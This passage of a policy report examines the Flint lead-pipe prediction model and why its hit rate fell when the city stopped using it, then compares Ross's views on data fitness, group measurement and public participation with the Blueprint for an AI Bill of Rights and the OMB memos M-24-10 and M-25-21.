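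At first, officials chose homes with high lead readings or vulnerable residents. Of the first 171 digs in the main program, 165 found lead, but these homes were not representative of the whole city. The researchers therefore asked for inspections elsewhere with a hydrovac, a truck that exposes pipes using water jets and a vacuum. A hydrovac inspection could cost as little as $250, while an unnecessary full excavation cost about $2,500. The researchers fed the results back into the model and favored inspections that would add the most information. A second statistical layer adjusted for location, pulling estimates for areas with few inspections toward the citywide average. This made the estimates less noisy but could hide real local differences until crews had checked more homes in those areas.

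On 1,606 homes held back for testing, the model caught 97 percent of the hazardous lines and wrongly flagged about 27 percent of the safe ones. (One passage of the paper swaps the two error rates, but its other figures fit only the rates given here.) These rates imply that roughly one in eight of the homes the model classed as safe had a hazardous line. The share was probably lower across the city, since the test homes had more lead than average, but residents whose homes the crews skipped still had some reason to worry.

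### Why the hit rate fell

Ross says the share of digs that found lead fell from 70 percent to 15 percent when the city stopped using the model. Both figures match the account by Alexis Madrigal of *The Atlantic*, which Route Fifty reprinted as *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019).

| Period and area | Homes checked | Hazardous lines found | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, whole city | 8,833 | 6,228 | 70% |
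| 2018 to mid-December, whole city | 10,531 | 1,567 | 15% |
| January to August 2018, Fifth Ward | 163 | 156 | 96% |
| January to August 2018, Second Ward | 1,220 | 46 | 4% |

The model was not solely responsible for the 70 percent hit rate. Abernethy and colleagues write that their work had less influence on which homes got new pipes than on which homes crews inspected, because replacements involved more politics and logistics. They report a hit rate of 81 percent for replacement visits up to September 2017, and estimate from a simulation that following their method fully would have raised it to 98 percent. The lower 70 percent figure probably includes the cheaper inspections, some of which were made to learn about the city.

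The method changed for several reasons. Flint hired the engineering firm AECOM to run the program from 2018. They signed the contract on December 28, 2017, almost three months after the previous manager's had ended, so there was no handover. Eric Schwartz, one of the researchers, emailed AECOM's project manager five times between January and May and got no reply. The manager said he had received only a map, while Schwartz said his team had offered a probability score for every address.

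Politics also played a part. The project manager said the city did not want to explain to a council member why a district had no work. Residents complained that crews had dug up a neighbor's pipe but not theirs. In mid-2018, after hydrovac inspections had missed some lead, Mayor Karen Weaver chose full excavation instead and had crews dig at every house on selected blocks.

Ross says the digs were spread unequally across neighborhoods. Between January and August, the Second Ward got about 32 percent of them and the Fifth Ward about 4 percent, although the model predicted far more lead in the Fifth. Ross adds that richer, whiter neighborhoods were getting reassurance while lower-income Black neighborhoods kept their lead pipes. The research supports part of this claim, since it found that cheaper homes were more likely to have lead, but neither source gives the racial makeup of the wards.

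Some of the fall would have happened anyway. The 2017 crews had started where lead was most common, and the city had fewer hazardous lines than people thought. In 2016 the researchers had estimated that 20,600 to 37,100 lines needed replacing. New Pittsburgh Courier's *Flint's water crisis nears a technical end* reports that by mid-2025 the city had replaced about 11,000 and had yet to excavate at about 2,500 homes because residents had refused or not responded. Vacant homes may account for part of the difference. But the Fifth Ward figures show that crews could still find lead almost every time they dug in the right place.

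The city agreed to return to the model in early 2019, after the state threatened to suspend payments and an environmental group challenged the program in court. Flint eventually checked nearly every occupied home, so the main harm from dropping the model was that families with lead pipes waited longer while crews dug up copper ones.

### Would public participation have helped?

In 2022 Ross used the same hit rates to explain the difference between equal and equitable spending. By 2026 she was using the story to make a point about public participation. She told Data-Smart City Solutions that the researchers had not engaged the public. She thinks changing the method would have been "politically untenable" if residents had helped collect data and tested their water before and after the work.

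This claim is about something that didn't happen, and the evidence for it is mixed. Abernethy and colleagues describe working with officials and contractors, but say little about consulting residents on the model. Some residents wanted the city to use it. Water Online (2019) quotes Arthur Woodson telling the city council, "They should've been using the model," and complaining that residents had never been able to speak to AECOM. If more people like him had been involved from the start, the mayor might have found it harder to make the change.

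But public support would not have produced a handover between contractors or an answer to Schwartz's emails. A community group, Concerned Pastors for Social Action, was already pressing the city through the courts to put lead removal first, but the change still happened. More meetings might have increased the pressure to dig everywhere, since each resident had good reason to want certainty about their own pipe.

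Trust was also unusually hard to win in Flint. ProPublica notes that local decisions were not accountable to voters for about three and a half years, and that officials had insisted nothing was seriously wrong with the water. AECOM's project manager said residents would not trust a computer model, although he cited no survey. Ross could be right that participation would have built that trust, but a convincing test would compare similar cities that used the model with and without public participation. Such a comparison may be possible because, according to the University of Michigan's *Getting the Lead Out*, the researchers' work led to a company, BlueConduit, that offers the method to other communities.

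The city might have resolved the residents' complaint, and kept the model's advantage, by promising to check every home, starting with those most likely to have lead. Public discussion could have led the city to this compromise, because residents objected to being left out and the model was needed only to set the order of the checks.

Participation can also favor people who are already organized. Ross's story about the post-Katrina surveys suggests this, because a neighborhood that has the resources to survey its houses can probably also get many residents to a public meeting. A city could recruit residents from the areas predicted to have the most lead and pay them for their time. That takes months, and in Flint each month of delay left people drinking water from lead pipes. The city could have started on the homes with the highest predicted risk while it discussed the order of the rest.

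## How her views compare with federal AI rules

Ross's test for data closely matches one in the federal rules on AI. The Biden and Trump administrations each issued a binding memo on how agencies use AI, and both memos require agencies to assess whether data are fit for a system's intended purpose. The memos differ more on measuring results by group and on public participation, where the Trump administration's memo requires less.

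Ross described her test in June 2026, after OSTP and OMB had published all of these documents. A match between her test and a document shows that they agree, but not that either influenced the other.

### The Blueprint's advice on data

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights has five principles. Automated systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate, and should protect people's privacy. People should know when a system affects them and how, and they should be able to turn to a human instead. The principles cover private companies as well as government. But the Blueprint is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy", a passage quoted by Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024), in *Who Followed the Blueprint?*

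A technical companion in the same document advises developers to use high-quality data that are relevant to the task and representative of the communities where they plan to use the system. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy also wanted developers to consult "diverse communities, stakeholders, and domain experts" about a system's risks.

The Blueprint's advice on reusing data is the part most relevant to Ross's SNAP example. It calls for extra oversight when someone uses data from a sensitive area, such as criminal justice, for another purpose. The new use should be legal, and its benefits to the people affected should outweigh the risks. The Blueprint's general warning about the harm of reusing data would cover food aid records, though they are not among its examples.

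Ross's objection is narrower than the concern in the Blueprint and would mostly disappear if states verified every Social Security number. The Blueprint's concern would remain even then, because the government would still be looking for fraud with information people gave to get food aid.

### How the Blueprint fed into M-24-10

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order directing OMB to set minimum practices for government AI. The order named the Blueprint as one source for these practices, and listed public consultation, checks on data quality and action against discrimination among them. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace how the Blueprint's provisions reached OMB's memo and find that some sentences on real-world testing are the same in both documents.

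Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to the memo, so she has inside knowledge but also an interest in the Blueprint's legacy. The executive order and the shared sentences are public, so the case doesn't depend on her account. No comparable evidence connects Ross to either text.

OMB released a draft of the memo two days after the order. It took public comments from November 2 to December 5, 2023, according to its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), and issued the final version in March 2024.

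### What M-24-10 required before an agency used AI

The Office of Management and Budget's memo gave each agency 60 days to appoint a Chief AI Officer responsible for carrying it out. Agencies also had to review every current or planned use of AI and decide which were rights-impacting. A use was rights-impacting if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that significantly affected a particular person's rights, opportunities or access to critical services.

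Agencies had to presume that certain uses of AI, including detecting fraud in government services, were rights-impacting. Only the Chief AI Officer could make an exception. The officer had to base it on a written risk assessment and report it to OMB within 30 days.

Before using a rights-impacting system, an agency had to:

1. Complete an AI impact assessment covering the system's purpose, expected benefits, risks and data.
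2. Test the system in conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. Have officials who did not develop the system review the assessment and the test results.
4. Check whether the system performed worse for some demographic groups, and reduce disparities that caused unlawful discrimination, harmful bias or less equitable results.
5. Consult affected communities and use their feedback.

The data section of the impact assessment is the closest match to Ross's test. Agencies had to assess the quality of the data and its "fitness to the AI's intended purpose". They had to document where the data came from, how representative it was, and why it was relevant to the task. They also had to show whether it covered the range of cases the system would handle, and what the agency or vendor had done about any gaps. If an agency couldn't get the data from a vendor, it had to get a description good enough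 to answer these questions.

The wording is almost the same as Ross's, but data quality specialists have long talked about fitness for purpose. In the same section, OMB cites its 2019 memo on information quality.

For Ross, the stakes determine how good the data must be, whereas under M-24-10 they mainly determined whether an agency had to do an assessment at all. OMB set no minimum accuracy for rights-impacting systems, and it applied the same requirements to a tool that might delay a benefit as to one that might end it.

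The testing requirement partly made up for this. In the invented SNAP example, an agency could truthfully report that 99 percent of honest people's Social Security numbers were correct, but a realistic test would show that most of the tool's fraud flags were wrong. OMB advised agencies not to use a system unless testing showed that it would deliver its benefits and that they had sufficiently reduced its risks.

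The discrimination check depended on the kind of disaggregated data Ross promoted in government. OMB required agencies to compare a system's performance across groups but didn't explain how to do so when their records had no demographic fields. It also advised them to look for proxies, attributes that can stand in for a protected one, as a zip code can for race.

Agencies had to consult the public on their approach to the risk practices, which included assessing data, so people could in principle have commented on whether the data were good enough, as Ross wants. But agencies could choose among methods ranging from public hearings to customer feedback forms, and they did not have to publish their impact assessments. As a result, someone filling in a feedback form would probably never learn what data the system used.

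### Duties during use, and the exceptions

Once a rights-impacting system was running, the agency had to monitor it, train the staff who used it, and have people review it at least once a year. The agency had to notify individuals when AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits. Where feasible, it also had to let them appeal to a human or opt out of the AI.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) made exceptions for fraud detection. Agencies did not have to offer an opt-out from a system they used only to find fraud, or consult the people they were investigating. OMB suggested they consider consulting civil society groups or outside experts instead.

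Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to comply or stop using the system, though they could ask OMB for one extension of up to a year. A Chief AI Officer could waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to report each waiver to OMB, and the agency had to publish a summary of it where the law allowed.

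M-24-10 would still not have covered much of what worries Ross about SNAP. States run the program, and the memo bound only federal agencies. It also excluded software that only follows rules written by people. USDA's search for duplicate Social Security numbers appears to use this kind of software, so it would not need an AI impact assessment. The memo that replaced M-24-10 has the same exclusion.

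### What M-25-21 kept and dropped

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that the revocation did not cancel what agencies had already done under the order. M-24-10 therefore stayed in force until OMB replaced it on April 3, 2025, only four months after its deadline for the risk practices.

OMB replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memo merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one category, high-impact AI. It kept the Chief AI Officers, the public inventories of AI uses, the impact assessments, and the requirement to stop using systems that don't comply. Friedler and Selbst find this continuity more striking than the changes.

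Agencies must still assess the quality of their data and whether the data suit the AI's intended purpose. But the impact assessment no longer has to document how representative the data are or how the agency or vendor dealt with gaps. The rules now mention representativeness only as a topic for agencies' internal data policies.

M-25-21 moved closer to Ross's views in two ways. OMB reminds agencies that risk management should be proportionate to the expected risk. This could support her view that higher stakes call for better data, although OMB's stated aim was to reduce unnecessary work. Agencies must also consider the effects of not using AI, which in Flint included a longer wait for families with lead pipes.

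The cuts to equity requirements are larger. Agencies no longer have to compare a system's performance across demographic groups. They must describe any information in the data about legally protected classes and, where feasible, look for effects that may violate civil rights law. Finding such a violation might require comparing groups, but OMB lets each agency choose its method, so an agency could record that its data include race without ever calculating error rates by race.

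Agencies also no longer have to consult affected communities, notify people of adverse AI decisions or offer an opt-out. Where appropriate, they must still give the public a way to submit feedback, and offer human review and appeals. In Flint, Ross wanted much more public participation than a feedback form.

M-25-21 also exempts small, temporary pilots from the minimum practices if the Chief AI Officer approves the pilots. Agencies should still apply the practices where practicable, and let people choose whether to take part when possible. But the exemption doesn't require an agency to leave people's benefits unchanged while it tests a tool.

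The administration said it wanted agencies to adopt AI faster. In a White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". The administration had also revoked Biden's orders on racial equity, one of which supplied M-24-10's definition of algorithmic discrimination. Friedler and Selbst connect the cuts to equity provisions with the administration's general hostility to equity concerns. But they acknowledge that the reason for a particular cut can be hard to identify, because the new memo is about a third shorter overall.

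Ross doesn't appear to have commented on M-25-21. Her employer, the Federation of American Scientists, described it in 2026 as similar to the Biden-era guidance but more flexible and more dependent on individual agencies.

### Three of Ross's points beside the texts

| Ross's point | Blueprint (advice) | M-24-10 (binding, 2024–2025) | M-25-21 (binding, from April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match data to the use and its stakes | Use relevant, high-quality data; take extra care when reusing sensitive data | Assess fitness for purpose if AI affects rights or safety | Assess fitness for purpose if AI is high-impact, with less documentation |
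| Measure by group | Test for disparities | Compare performance across demographic groups | No comparison required; look for possible civil rights violations |
| Involve the public | Consult diverse communities | Consult affected communities | Provide a way to submit feedback "where appropriate" |

Ross's views match the federal AI rules least closely on measuring by group, because she has argued for disaggregated data in government but apparently not for using them to test AI.

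### A different meaning of "bias"

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government. It directs agencies to buy large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, only if they are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. In December 2025, OMB issued memo M-26-04 on how to apply those principles in contracts.

"Bias" in this order means that a model's answers favor a political or social view. M-24-10 mainly addressed the risk that a system might treat some groups worse than others. A fraud detection tool could wrongly flag far more minority applicants than majority ones without expressing any opinion, so a test for ideological neutrality would not detect the problem.

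Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) says that neutrality is a reasonable aim but that a truly neutral system is "difficult—if not impossible" to build. It recommends that the government apply the order evenly to avoid replacing one political slant with another.

### Whether agencies followed the rules

Starting in October 2023, Lage and colleagues searched the public records of 15 federal departments and found that only Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs had mentioned the Blueprint by name. They counted 12 departments whose work fit at least one of its principles, but much of that work began before the Blueprint or responded to executive orders. The Department of Health and Human Services, for example, had published an AI strategy in January 2021.

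The researchers concluded that the Blueprint had little or no effect on the departments. Their method would miss officials who used it without citing it, and the study covers roughly the Blueprint's first year, before OMB made parts of it binding.

Most evidence on the memos comes from inventories in which agencies list their own AI uses. Brookings analyzed the inventories from 2023 to 2025 and interviewed current and former technologists at eight agencies. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, up 69 percent from the year before, and classified 445 of them as high-impact.

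Agencies left out some required information about how they were managing risks for more than 85 percent of the high-impact systems in operation. They may have done the work without reporting it, and M-25-21 gave them until April 3, 2026, to document the minimum practices, while these inventories were for 2025. But because of the gaps, the public often can't tell whether an agency has done the required checks, which makes it harder for people to take the role Ross wants them to have.

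Agencies also have some freedom to decide which systems the rules cover. Of the AI uses that Brookings could match from 2024 to 2025, 175 kept their higher-risk status and 32 lost it, including nine in Justice Department law enforcement. Agencies removed the status from more than half of the 32 on the grounds that the AI's output was not the principal basis for a decision.

M-24-10 already used the phrase "principal basis" in its definition of rights-impacting AI, although Brookings presents it as a new and narrower test. The list of presumed uses did change. It used to cover AI that would "control or significantly influence" a decision, and now covers only AI that is a principal basis for it. If a tool flags possible fraud but a caseworker makes the final decision, an agency now has a stronger argument that the tool is not high-impact.

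Even agencies within the Department of Homeland Security interpreted "principal basis" differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement classed uses as not high-impact when the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection classed its uses as high-impact while noting that the output was not the sole basis.

Human review also takes staff. In October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cuts, though one official's remark doesn't establish how the department runs its AI systems. M-25-21 still requires human oversight of high-impact AI, so an agency without enough people to provide it would have to stop using the system or get a waiver from its own Chief AI Officer.
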